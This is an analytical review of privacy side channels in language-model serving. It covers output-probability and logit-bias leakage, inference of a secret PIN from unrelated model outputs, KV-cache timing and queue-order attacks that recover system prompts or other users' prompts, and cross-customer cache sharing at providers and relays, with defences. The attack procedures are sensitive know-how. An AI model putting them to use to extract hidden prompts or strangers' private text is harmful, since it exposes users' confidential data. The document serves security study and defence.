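Someone who runs an open model can make all of its probabilities available. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) states that the serving program vLLM can return any number of them. *The Model's Tell* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, also report probabilities for the input tokens, and uses these to detect requests meant to extract protected text. These probabilities can therefore help a defender who keeps them private.

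Commercial services return much less, and what they return depends on the model. Google's Vertex AI platform began returning log probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer reports that the two newer models do not return them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still does. Another thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, concerns a newer Google interface that has no setting for requesting them.

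OpenAI's older models provided more output probabilities. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that a request for 20 probabilities per token worked with GPT-4.1 nano. But OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists that model's announced shutdown date as 23 October 2026 and states that newer reasoning models may not support every setting.

Developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed* got some probabilities from the models GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 after turning reasoning off, although O'Reilly states that OpenAI returns none for the GPT-5 series. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2 returned the probability of the chosen token but failed when developers asked for two or more alternatives. GPT-5.4 failed at first but later returned 20 alternatives. These results look more like software faults than a settled policy.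 According to O'Reilly, Anthropic returns no probabilities.

### What a limit of twenty achieves

Twenty probabilities give 19 differences, far too few to determine 4,096 unknown numbers. Knowing which tokens are in the top 20 also helps, but a 20-token limit still leaves out most of the information PILS needs.

Output probabilities can reveal details of the input that the question didn't ask about. Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple showed photographs to three models and asked for a one-word answer on whether some object was in the picture. They then trained simple classifiers to predict other facts about the photograph from the models' scores for candidate answer words. One such fact was whether the photograph included a person, which the question never mentioned. With the top 20 scores, the classifiers were right 58% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With several hundred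 scores they reached 90% to 92%, nearly as good as the 93% to 94% they got from the models' internal activations.

The limit therefore removed most of the leak for this fact. Results were better for some other details. In tests on artificial images, about 100 training examples were enough to beat chance. All of these results are for inferring attributes of images, so they don't show that an attacker could reconstruct a written prompt from 20 scores.

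Limiting the number of returned probabilities doesn't protect a prompt if customers can get the rest another way. Many services have offered a setting called logit bias, which adds a chosen amount to one token's score. The smallest addition that makes an unlikely token score highest equals the gap between its original score and the top one, so a customer can measure that gap by trial and error. Morris and colleagues showed that this method can recover the full distribution even if the service returns only text, though it takes many requests for each token. Nazir and colleagues say that removing the setting would block their attack. Some services had removed it by the time they wrote in 2025, but others still offered it.

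Morris and colleagues considered only one defence foolproof, returning text alone and always choosing the most likely token. Their own work shows that the service would also have to remove logit bias. Even then, an attacker can still use the wording of the answer. Ye and colleagues found that their text-only attack worked slightly better on less random answers, with 6.9% exact recovery at a low randomness setting and 4.6% at a very high one. They also tried adding noise inside the target model. This hindered the attack more than random sampling did, but even the version that best balanced protection and answer quality lowered the quality of the model's answers by about 8%.

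### Why repeated answers still leak

When a service picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, each answer is a small sample from the hidden distribution. In the example above, "Cheers" would open about 40 of every 10,000 answers from the wine shop's assistant, but only about one of every 10,000 from the hospital's. A customer could tell the two apart by counting across many answers. Counting is impractical for much rarer tokens, which is why Morris and colleagues needed far fewer requests with logit bias than with random sampling.

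An attacker who has the model's weights can do without counting. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, told the model to keep it secret, and asked only for lists of random even numbers. For each possible PIN $s$, they calculated how likely the model would have been to write the lists $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(n)}$ if that PIN had been in the prompt:

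$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{T_i} \log P\bigl(y^{(i)} \mid s\bigr)$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in list $i$, and normalizing by it keeps long lists from counting for more than short ones. The best guess is the PIN that makes the observed lists least surprising.

To make sure the model wasn't just copying the PIN, Bhardwaj and colleagues threw out every list that contained it, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. From about 20 remaining lists per PIN, they identified 24 of 50 PINs from all 10,000 possibilities. The right PIN was among the top five guesses for 36 of the 50, so someone with five attempts at a keypad would succeed in most cases.

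The attacker needs the model's weights, a close copy of the system prompt's wording, and the format of the secret. The attack compares candidates, so it can't discover a secret that isn't among them. Other models were less vulnerable: the attack recovered one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. Both the secret and the requested output were numbers, and the researchers haven't yet tested passwords with letters or ordinary prose. The attack also depends on the model's answers varying. When the model chose only from the numbers 1 to 10, it produced nearly the same list every time, and the attacker did no better than chance.

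Stricter instructions reduced the leak but did not stop it. In a simpler test, the attacker had one list and had to decide which of four PINs, if any, was in the prompt. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The attacker was right 79% of the time with the usual secrecy instruction, and 44% when the prompt warned the model that someone would check its output for leaks. Adding random noise to the scores of number tokens also seemed to help, but that test covered only six PINs and also changed the model's numerical precision. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend keeping passwords and sensitive records out of any context from which a model writes text for outsiders.

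## Can one customer detect another's text through a shared cache?

If a server shares its prefix cache among customers, a request that begins with the same text as someone else's recent request skips part of the prefill and is answered sooner. Some servers also move such requests forward in the queue. A customer can therefore test whether someone else recently sent a particular text by sending a guess and checking whether the answer comes unusually early.

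### How much time a hit saves

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated the difference for a single token. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. An Nvidia A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second, so with a 7-billion-parameter model a miss costs

$$\frac{2 \times 7 \times 10^{9}}{312 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.045 \text{ milliseconds.}$$

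On a hit, the processor only has to read the token's keys and values from its memory. Reading them, about half a megabyte, takes 0.00035 milliseconds. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a miss takes 0.45 milliseconds, while a hit still takes almost no time.

By this estimate, 1,000 matching tokens save 45 milliseconds on the smaller model and 450 on the larger one. The estimate assumes a fully busy processor, which is unrealistic for short prompts, but it is close to a measurement with a long prompt. *Governing the KV Cache* reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on an A100 took 149.6 milliseconds to produce its first token without a cached prefix, and 32.8 with a cached prefix of 2,119 tokens. The saving was 117 milliseconds, compared with an estimate of 95.

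Each matching token saves more time in a longer prompt, because attention compares every token with all earlier ones. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) models the prefill time for a prompt of $n$ tokens, $k$ of them cached, as proportional to $n(n-k)$.

### When hits and misses look different

Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, measured how four conditions affect the timing signal. They timed many cache hits and misses and calculated how much the two distributions overlap. At 100% overlap, an attacker cannot use timing to distinguish a hit from a miss.

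- **Prefix length:** longer matches produced a larger gap. For each model, the gap became noticeable only above a certain length.
- **Model size:** larger models had larger gaps, and the gaps appeared at shorter lengths. With a model of only half a billion parameters, the difference was negligible.
- **Load:** as more requests arrived per second, waiting time came to dominate the delay, and hits became nearly indistinguishable from misses on every model.
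- **Hardware:** the same 7-billion-parameter model had a smaller gap on an H100 than on an A100, because the newer processor computes misses faster.

In a ten-minute test with a 13-billion-parameter model, attacks stopped succeeding when the overlap was above about 60%. This threshold applies to one model and workload, and an attacker who can repeat a measurement may be able to use a weaker signal. Song and colleagues tested repeated measurements with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A single measurement detected 88% of one-token hits and misclassified 10% of misses as hits, an advantage of 0.78. Combining several measurements raised detection to 99% and lowered false alarms to 0.3%, an advantage of about 0.99. A busy server therefore makes an attack harder but not necessarily impossible. It also overwrites old cache entries sooner, which leaves the attacker less time.

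### Why a probe changes the cache

Repeating a measurement is tricky because the server also caches the attacker's own requests. A wrong guess is slow the first time but may be fast the second time, when it matches the attacker's earlier request. An attacker who ignored this could wrongly conclude that another customer had sent the same text.

Researchers can make the same mistake when they measure the signal. In the Qwen test, *Governing the KV Cache* used the server's records to check that the supposedly uncached requests had a cache hit rate below 5%.

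An attacker can push old entries out of the cache with unrelated requests, but this also removes the victim's text. Song and colleagues could work around this because their target was an application's system prompt, which the application adds to every conversation. The attacker only had to send the application another message to put the prompt back in the cache. A private message sent once doesn't come back after the cache is cleared, so the attacker gets roughly one clean measurement per guess and can't rely on the 99% detection rate.

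Each wrong guess also takes up memory, and enough of them will eventually displace the text the attacker is looking for.

### Recovering a system prompt one token at a time

Song and colleagues ran their main attack on SGLang, whose cache can match prefixes token by token. The attacker could use a chatbot with a hidden system prompt and also send requests directly to the server behind it. A language model trained on similar system prompts predicted likely next tokens, and the attacker used response times to identify the correct one before moving on to the next token.

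The researchers report recovering tokens with an 89% success rate, using an average of 5.6 guesses and 111 requests per recovered token. That is about 20 requests per guess, so the count apparently excludes the requests that clear the cache. Clearing it took about five seconds each time.

The 89% is not the share of the text that the attack recovered. Even in the best 100 of the 200 target prompts, it recovered an average of only 11.6 tokens each. The longest recovered passage was 81 tokens and took 10,260 requests. *Governing the KV Cache* credits the attack with 100% success on both vLLM and SGLang, which doesn't match these results.

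The attack usually stopped because the language model didn't produce the right token within the allowed number of attempts, not because the timing was unclear, so a better language model would recover more. But the test already favoured the attacker in one respect, because the attacker's training examples came from the same synthetic collection as the target prompts.

### Reading the order of the queue

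An attacker can also detect a match from the order in which answers arrive. By default, SGLang sorted waiting requests by how many of their first tokens were already in the cache, and served the longest match first. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) describes an attack called PromptPeek that exploits this rule. The attacker keeps the server busy with filler requests so that the guesses have to wait. A correct guess matches one token more than the wrong ones and is answered before them. This one-token difference is enough to change the order, so the attacker doesn't need to measure fractions of a millisecond.

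Wu and colleagues tested the attack on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They used forms with blanks to fill in, prompts that give the model a role, and single instructions. In the table, "guesses" is the average number needed per prompt.

| Prompts | Recovered in full, nothing known | Guesses | Input recovered in full, template known | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 forms | 56 (31%) | 4,843 | 170 (94%) | 3,115 |
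| 153 role prompts | 120 (78%) | 1,502 | 151 (99%) | 1,234 |
| 1,000 instructions | 899 (90%) | 2,183 | 997 (99.7%) | 948 |

The researchers' headline success rates, 95% with no prior knowledge and 99% with a known template, are higher than some of these figures because they also count partly recovered prompts. The difference matters most for forms, where the reported success rate was 87% when the attacker didn't know the template, but only 31% of the prompts were recovered in full.

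In the best-known example, an attacker who knew the rest of a fitness form's wording recovered the user's sex, age, weight and height ("male", "35", "90kg" and "5 feet 9 inches") in 60 guesses. This case was favourable, since forms took 3,115 guesses on average. The count of 60 also excludes filler requests. Each round of guesses needed more than 30 of these, so sending the 60 guesses one at a time would have required around 2,000 additional requests.

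More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but a few rare words took thousands. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. Names and unusual words are therefore the hardest for this attack to recover, whereas Słowikowski and Majewski found them easier to recover from activations than common words.

On a simulated server, the attack recovered nearly the whole prompt with up to 200 users, but together those users sent fewer than one request per second. With more users, their requests filled the graphics processor's memory and pushed out the target sooner. Wu and colleagues expect the attack to remain effective on busier systems that move old caches to ordinary memory or disk, but they didn't test this.

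### Why 16-token blocks defeat blind guessing

The main objection to these results is that many servers don't reveal one-token matches. vLLM's cache matches only full blocks, usually of 16 tokens, so a guess with 15 correct tokens looks the same as one with none. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible blocks is

$$100{,}000^{16} = 10^{80}.$$

On a server that matches single tokens, an attacker can confirm each token before guessing the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000, finding 16 tokens therefore takes at most $16 \times 100{,}000 = 1.6$ million guesses. *Governing the KV Cache* uses a vocabulary of 152,000, which gives about $10^{83}$ possible 16-token blocks, and notes that vLLM's current engine no longer allows one-token blocks.

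The figure of $10^{80}$ is based on the assumption that every sequence of tokens is equally likely, but real text is more predictable than that. If a language model could predict each token correctly half the time, it would get a whole block right about once in 65,000 attempts. A single surname or spelling mistake in the block could make the odds far worse. In a test by Song and colleagues, increasing the smallest shareable unit from one token to four lowered the recovery rate from 91.5% to 49.0%.

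The objection also applies to the evidence behind vLLM's security warning. According to OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r*, the people who reported the timing leak tested it with the block size reduced to two tokens. Their results show that the signal exists, but not that someone could reconstruct free text at the usual block size. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) gives the same flaw a severity of 2.6 out of 10 and rates the attack as complex.

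### What a known template changes

Guessing a whole block is feasible when the attacker already knows most of it. Suppose a health application puts each user's age into a fixed sentence. Anyone who uses the application may be able to learn or guess that wording. If only the age is unknown, the attacker has about 100 candidates to test, whether a block contains 16 tokens or 128.

*Governing the KV Cache* makes this argument with a bank's request to show an account's transactions for a given month. An eight-digit account number has $10^8$ possible values, or between $10^4$ and $10^6$ if the attacker knows the digits that identify the branch or issuer. An attacker who knows the rest of the text needs only one guess to check whether a particular account number is in the cache.

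That condition covers all the text before the field and any text after it in the same block. If that block contains an unknown weight with 150 plausible values, the 100 ages become 15,000 combinations. If an earlier block contains an unknown name, the attacker has to find the name first.

Zheng and colleagues tested a template attack on vLLM with 16-token blocks and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They simulated a medical service whose template had fields for age, sex, disease history, symptoms, duration and the kind of advice wanted. The attacker knew the template and had learned from other patients' data which entries tend to occur together. The researchers used 400 completed forms, half of them generated by ChatGPT.

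They also tested the attack under limits meant to resemble a real service: five minutes, 5,000 requests per minute and enough memory for 250,000 tokens. The table shows the two most successful of their four methods for choosing guesses.

| How the attacker chose guesses | Limits | Disease | Symptoms | Whole form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | No | 67.5% | 53.8% | 49.0% |
| Word by word | Yes | 62.0% | 12.5% | 9.5% |
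| From links between fields | No | 59.0% | 27.5% | 26.5% |
| From links between fields | Yes | 54.0% | 13.5% | 12.5% |

The paper's introduction gives success rates of 62% for diseases and 13.5% for symptom descriptions. Both figures appear in the results, but no single method achieved both. The best result for a whole form under the limits was 12.5%. The word-by-word method's listed average time of 348 seconds exceeds the five-minute limit, so the 62% may be slightly too high.

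The big drop for symptoms shows how much the number of possibilities matters. The word-by-word method averaged about 500,000 attempts per form without limits and about 2,200 with them. Timing was a smaller problem. For prompts of 800 and 1,600 tokens, the attacker's timing model correctly identified matching fields in about 97% and up to 100% of cases.

### Caches that match by meaning

Semantic caches, which return a stored answer to any sufficiently similar question, give a much stronger timing signal. A hit takes milliseconds while a miss can take several seconds, so the attacker can tell them apart with almost no statistical analysis.

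Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could find out that a named person had been linked to a particular illness. They used GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with its usual similarity threshold. In each round, the simulated victim asked one question that combined the right name and illness and several that did not. The wording of the question with the right combination varied between rounds.

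| What the victim asked about | Attacker reports a match, one probe | Attacker reports a match, five probes |
|---|---|---|
| Right name, right illness | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| Right name, other illness | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Other name, right illness | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Something unrelated | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The paper gives an average false-alarm rate of 5.6% for five probes, but half of the questions in that average were unrelated to the target. When the victim had asked about the right person but a different illness, the rate was 15%. An attacker who wants to know which illness Alice has would face this higher rate.

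The attacker's own probes are a particular problem here because the cache stores them, and a stored question also matches later rephrasings of itself. To avoid this, Song and colleagues chose probes too different to match each other and cleared the cache after each round.

Zheng and colleagues searched a semantic cache for legal questions without knowing the topic in advance. Their program learned from 200,000 real consultations and tried questions from different areas until one got a fast answer. Its success rate ranged from 43% for questions on infringement to 100% for those on traffic accidents and two other subjects. The samples were small, with about 30 ChatGPT-generated test questions in each of 13 subjects. A success means the attacker found a question with a similar meaning, not that they recovered the wording.

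### Caches that reuse retrieved documents

Prefix caching protects text that follows an opening the attacker doesn't know. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, using a 300-token document. Correctly guessing the document saved 17.7 milliseconds when the attacker knew the exact text before it. When the attacker had that text wrong, the saving was 0.06 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from noise.

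Some newer systems remove this protection by reusing a retrieved document's cache wherever the document appears in a prompt. Sun and colleagues tested one such setup, vLLM combined with LMCache, using prompts of 16,000 tokens. The average time to first token was 8,120 milliseconds when the document was new and 7,656 when it was cached. The difference was less than 6% of the total but statistically significant in 30 measurements. An attacker could use this difference to learn that another customer had recently consulted a particular document.

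The same paper describes an attack called SpliceLeak, which aims to recover the private text in front of the document. The attack first estimates that text's length from the response time. The paper claims single-token precision in one place and an accuracy of plus or minus 30 tokens in another. The difference matters because the next step requires the exact length.

SpliceLeak then guesses the private text, working backwards from the document, with a reported success rate of 100%. But in the tests on hidden instructions and free-form questions, the attacker chose each token from 21 candidates, and the researchers made sure the right one was always among them. A real attacker would have to find the right candidate first. The result shows that timing can confirm a correct guess, but not that someone could reconstruct an unknown message.

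In another test, the attacker identified a patient's illness from five possibilities, again with 100% success. The response took 98 milliseconds for the right illness and about 1,155 for a wrong one. Sun and colleagues explain that a wrong guess broke the prefix match and forced a full prefill. This test therefore seems to measure ordinary prefix caching with a known template more than the reuse of documents.

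### Which secrets are exposed

The most exposed secrets are those with few possible values in otherwise known text, such as an age, a month or a diagnosis chosen from a menu. At 5,000 requests per minute, an attacker can make 25,000 attempts before a cache entry with a five-minute lifetime expires. That is enough to try every age or every four-digit code, but not all $10^8$ eight-digit account numbers.

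False alarms also limit how many guesses an attacker can usefully test. At the 0.3% rate that Song and colleagues achieved with repeated measurements, trying 100 ages would produce a false alarm about once in three searches. Trying every eight-digit account number would produce around 300,000 false alarms. An attacker who already suspects one account number can learn more from testing it than from searching through all of them.

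Known documents are also exposed, because the attacker can send the entire text and a long match saves a lot of time. In an application that used one DeepSeek account for all its users, Song and colleagues could usually tell which documents from a prepared list someone else had submitted. System prompts are vulnerable on servers that match single tokens, because the attacker can keep bringing them back into the cache. Prompts with conventional wording are especially vulnerable.

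Free text is much safer in a cache with 16-token blocks, unless the attacker can already predict nearly all of it. Random passwords and access keys are hard to recover from either kind of prefix cache because a language model can't predict them. Yan and Zhang prove a lower bound on the number of different guesses an attacker needs, and this bound rises with the secret's unpredictability. Text that follows an opening the attacker doesn't know is safe from ordinary prefix attacks, but not necessarily from attacks on semantic caches or caches that reuse documents.

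Pennas and colleagues estimated how common vulnerable secrets are. Software that detects personal information flagged 19% to 27% of prompts in three collections of conversations, and 76% in a collection of training instructions. A language model could guess the hidden information from its context in 23% to 53% of the flagged prompts. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the software also counts public facts, such as a president's name in a news article. The model guessed correctly on its first attempt much less often, between 1.5% and 5% of the time.

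Even a correct guess may not reveal whose text it was. Zheng and colleagues say their attack can't link a recovered entry to a particular user. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker may still identify the user if the text contains a name or account number, or if the attacker knows that only one coworker uses a certain template.

The attacker's request must also reach a machine with access to the victim's cache. Wu and colleagues ran the model on a single graphics processor, so this always happened in their tests. A large service may send the two customers' requests to different machines or keep their caches separate.

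## Do commercial services keep customers' caches apart?

On a commercial service, the provider decides which customers share a cache. Outsiders have to trust its documentation or run their own tests.

### What the 2024 audit found

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024, using only accounts they controlled. One account played the victim and sent a long string of random letters. Another account then sent a string that began with the same letters, and the researchers timed the response. For comparison, they timed responses to strings that nobody had sent before. Because the letters were random, no real customer could have put them in the cache.

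If the accounts don't share a cache, both sets of times should follow the same distribution. Gu and colleagues checked this with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the point where two sets differ most. For example, if 70% of the answers to repeated text arrive within half a second but only 20% of the answers to new text do, the difference at that point is 0.5. The test then calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. The researchers reported caching only when this would happen less than once in 100 million tests.

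They found caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected a model that turns whole texts into vectors for search, not the chat model they tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation said.

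At least nine providers actually had caches. DeepSeek's responses include a count of the input tokens that came from the cache. These counts confirmed that Gu and colleagues were getting cache hits, but the response times showed no difference. A timing test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a provider has no cache. The counts also indicated that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

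Where the researchers found a timing difference, response times separated likely hits from misses, but imperfectly. Most providers scored around 0.8 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, and the score fell to chance as the matching text got shorter. Larger models weren't clearly easier to test, although Pennas and colleagues had found bigger timing gaps with larger models on their own hardware. Commercial providers may run their larger models on more processors, which would shrink the gap.

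The researchers detected cache sharing for the search models at OpenAI and Azure only after the victim account had sent the same text 25 times. At most of the other providers, one request was enough. The researchers suspect that OpenAI and Azure distributed requests randomly among servers with separate caches. People send most private messages only once, so the risk at these two services was mainly to text that an application sends repeatedly.

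Gu and colleagues also tried to recover unknown text one token at a time, but they couldn't reliably detect a single additional matching token. The audit therefore showed that a stranger could check the cache for a long text they already had, but not that they could read someone else's prompts.

The researchers informed the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI had fixed its search model by the time the audit appeared in February 2025.

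### What providers document now

The large providers now state who can share a cache. The table draws on their documentation and, for Gemini and Anthropic's workspaces (subdivisions of a customer's account), on a review in *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

| Service | Who can share a cache | How long an entry lasts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in the same organisation and processing region | Depends on the model, at most 24 hours |
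| OpenAI models on Azure | Users of the same subscription | Up to an hour after last use, or up to 24 hours with extended retention |
| Anthropic, direct access | Users in the same workspace | Five minutes or an hour after last use |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Users in the same project | Five minutes by default in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code |
| Google Gemini | Users in the same project | For caches that customers create explicitly, as long as they choose |

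The sources disagree about Claude on Google Cloud. Google states that one project can't use another's cache, while Sun and colleagues say caches are separated only between organisations. A company that relies on projects to separate its departments should test whether its projects share a cache.

OpenAI now keeps cache entries for longer than it once did. When it introduced prompt caching in 2024, it said it always removed entries within an hour of their last use. The maximum is now 24 hours, and for some older models this 24-hour option is the default unless the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement. For its newer models, OpenAI offers a minimum lifetime of 12 hours at a higher price. It also says it may store the keys and values in encrypted form near the graphics processor, but encryption doesn't stop another customer from testing for cache hits.

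Anthropic keeps cached data for a shorter time. According to its *API and data retention*, the company holds the KV cache and cryptographic hashes in memory for the cache's lifetime and deletes them promptly afterwards.

These boundaries don't separate people whose requests go through the same account. Gu and colleagues give the example of a chief executive whose prompts contain sensitive business information and whose employees share the organisation's account. Some applications also send all their users' requests through one account, which is how Song and colleagues could detect other users' documents in an application built on DeepSeek.

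### How a relay puts strangers in one organisation

A relay does the same on a much larger scale. It gives each customer a separate key, so two customers, Alice and Bob, appear to have separate accounts. When Alice sends a prompt, the relay checks her key, replaces it with its own and forwards the request to a provider. The provider stores the cache under the relay's organisation. If Bob then sends a prompt with the same beginning through the relay, the provider treats it as coming from the same organisation and reuses Alice's cache. The provider has kept to its documented boundary, but Bob can learn that someone else sent that text.

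In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested this on OpenRouter in November and December 2025, with one model from each of three providers. Like Gu and colleagues, he used random text and his own accounts. He looked at response times and the number of cached input tokens, which some providers include in their responses.

| Provider | Different accounts, direct access | Different OpenRouter accounts, default mode | Different OpenRouter accounts, own provider keys |
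|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Hits in all responses that included a count | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Faster answers, 386 milliseconds on average compared with 428 | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Hits in 4.8% of requests | No sharing detected |

The 2024 audit found that Fireworks shared its cache among all customers. The result for direct access suggests that Fireworks had since separated them, but customers who reached it through OpenRouter still shared a cache. The timing difference at Fireworks would occur by chance in about four of every thousand trillion tests.

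The OpenAI result is much weaker. Only 12 of 250 tests (4.8%) were hits, well below the 50% that Fahey required to count a provider as sharing. But two accounts would essentially never choose the same long random text by accident, so even a few hits are good evidence that the accounts sometimes reached the same cache. At this rate, an attacker would usually get a miss even when the victim's text was cached.

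Timing was unreliable in these tests. When one account repeated its own text directly to Groq, the token counts confirmed cache hits, but the hits took longer on average than the misses. Token counts are a better signal because network delays don't affect them.

Fahey's tests show only that one customer could check whether another had submitted a particular known text. He warns that attackers might also reconstruct prompts token by token, and cites Gu and colleagues as having shown that this is feasible, but that team reported that they couldn't do it.

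Fahey first contacted OpenRouter on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to his private code repository. He sent an invitation but got no response.

### Where the relay loses track of the customer

Using one's own provider key changes several things, including the account, the route and possibly the machines that serve the request. Sun and colleagues tried to find out which of these matters. They relied mainly on token counts because their timing data distinguished cache hits from misses barely better than chance. They counted a result only if the victim's own repeat of the text produced a hit and an unrelated text did not. Without the first check, a cache that had failed to store anything would have looked like one that kept customers' data apart.

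None of the five open-source relay programs examined (NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API) assigns each customer a separate provider key by default. When two customers shared a key, one could detect the other's text through any of the five programs, at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Adding more keys doesn't solve the problem. Three of the programs choose a key separately for each request, so a customer's text eventually enters the cache behind every key. In one test with two keys, the second customer got a hit in all three trials where the program chose the same key for both customers, and in none of the three where it chose different keys. A pool of keys could also explain the few OpenAI hits in Fahey's tests, although requests reaching different machines would produce a similar pattern.

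At one provider, the researchers could independently vary the account and a request label that separates groups of cache entries. With the same account and label, the second customer got a cache hit in five out of five trials. Changing either one reduced this to zero out of five. Cache sharing depended on the identity that reached the provider, not on the key that the customer used at the relay.

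Requests sometimes go through two relays in a row, and the second can replace the labels that the first passes on. In one test, the second relay replaced the first one's customer labels with a single label, which let the customers detect each other's text again. Sub2API kept customers apart when it used its own connection for Grok models, but not when it used its general OpenAI connection, so a customer can't judge the risk from the name of the program a relay runs.

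### How common sharing is on relays

Sun and colleagues also tested OpenRouter's default mode. They started with the 28 closed chat models in its most-used rankings for the last week of July 2026. For 12 models, one account could detect another's text. One model showed no sharing on the route they tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and they didn't test the other four. Sharing therefore still occurred for 12 of the 13 models with a clear result, more than eight months after Fahey's first report to OpenRouter.

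The 12 models accounted for 33.7% of the tokens processed by the 28 models, or 7.1% of OpenRouter's total volume. These figures don't measure how many requests are exposed, because OpenRouter may send requests for the same model along different routes and the researchers used only one pair of accounts.

The researchers also found cache sharing on other commercial relays, though not always consistently. Of two services that run Sub2API, one produced a hit in only two of nine valid tests and the other in one of eight. The paper doesn't name these relays or include their operators' responses because the researchers were still reporting the problem to them.

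Relays can't easily give every customer a separate cache. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and a relay has to ask OpenAI for an additional organisation. Anthropic allows up to 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay that has more than 100 customers and uses one Anthropic organisation has to put some customers in the same workspace.

Even so, 100 workspaces would help a lot. If a relay spread 1,000 customers evenly over them, each customer would share a cache with nine others. Two randomly chosen customers would share a cache about 0.9% of the time, compared with 100% under a single account. But a hit would then narrow the possible senders to only nine other customers, making it easier to guess who sent the text.

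### What an attacker can learn through a relay

The simplest use is to check whether anyone is using a particular document or system prompt. A provider usually caches only texts above a minimum length, often 1,024 tokens, but a short private message can still be cached if it follows a long public text. Many coding agents put long public instructions before the private text in every request. Sun and colleagues found that 17 published sets of instructions for Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode each supplied at least 1,559 tokens that an outsider could reproduce, which is enough to meet a 1,024-token minimum.

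An outsider who knows the public instructions can still have difficulty reaching the private text that follows. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that each conversation includes details such as the working directory, the operating system version and recent code changes. Getting any of these wrong would end the cache match before it reached the user's words.

Sun and colleagues recovered unknown text through one commercial relay, under very favourable conditions. They planted eight secret words in a conversation on an account they controlled. The attacker knew all the text before them, and knew that each word was one of four possibilities, each exactly one token long. For each position, the attacker tried all four words and compared the cached-token counts. Only the right word extended the match by one token.

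The procedure got all eight words right by comparing 32 candidates, although 65,536 sequences were possible. The attacker's own guesses also entered the cache, so the researchers ran a parallel conversation without the victim's text to measure the effect of the guesses separately. When they repeated the whole experiment without the victim, no candidate stood out. The attack and its controls took 258 requests in all.

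This is better evidence than a simulation because the model and the relay were ordinary commercial services, but it is a single success with a tiny vocabulary. In two runs with eight candidates per position, the right word stood out at every position tested, but in each run one wrong candidate missed the cache entirely, so the procedure stopped without choosing a word. Sun and colleagues estimate that recovering eight words from a list of 2,048 with the same procedure would take 98,370 requests, about half of them for the control experiment. They found no commercial route on which they could reliably extract arbitrary text.

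The attack also requires counts that change with every token. The researchers tested eleven versions of Grok on one relay. One consistently reported such counts and four sometimes did, while others reported only multiples of 128 or gave erratic results. Coarse counts hide most correct guesses. In a local simulation with 192 words to identify, the attack recovered all of them from exact counts but only 16 or 17 when counts were rounded down to multiples of eight.

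OpenAI's newer models appear to prevent this kind of step-by-step recovery in another way. From GPT-5.6 onwards, the cache stores text up to certain breakpoints, usually the end of a message, and a later request gets a hit only if it matches all the text up to one of them. By this description, an attacker would have to guess a complete message, just as they would have to guess a complete block with vLLM's cache.

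### How a relay could keep its customers apart

Sun and colleagues propose that the customer's identity must be preserved up to the final cache lookup and the final write. A relay can do this by giving each customer a separate account that the provider keeps apart from the others, or by attaching to each request a label that the provider uses to separate cache entries.

The relay has to create this label itself, from the customer's verified identity and a secret key, because if customers could choose their own labels, an attacker could copy the victim's. In a test with NewAPI and a real OpenAI model, an attacker who copied the victim's label got a cache hit in all three trials. When the relay created the labels, the attacker got no hits, and the victim still benefited from their own cache. The relay must also keep the label when it retries a failed request or switches to a backup provider,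 and reject the request if it can't.

Complete separation is expensive because customers can no longer share a cache of the long public instructions at the start of their requests. Sun and colleagues estimated the cost by replaying 5,713 requests from real conversations, each placed after public instructions for a coding agent. Giving every customer a separate cache multiplied the modelled processing cost by 2.29 to 3.14. Sharing the cache of the public instructions and separating only what followed increased it by 1.7% to 2.5%.

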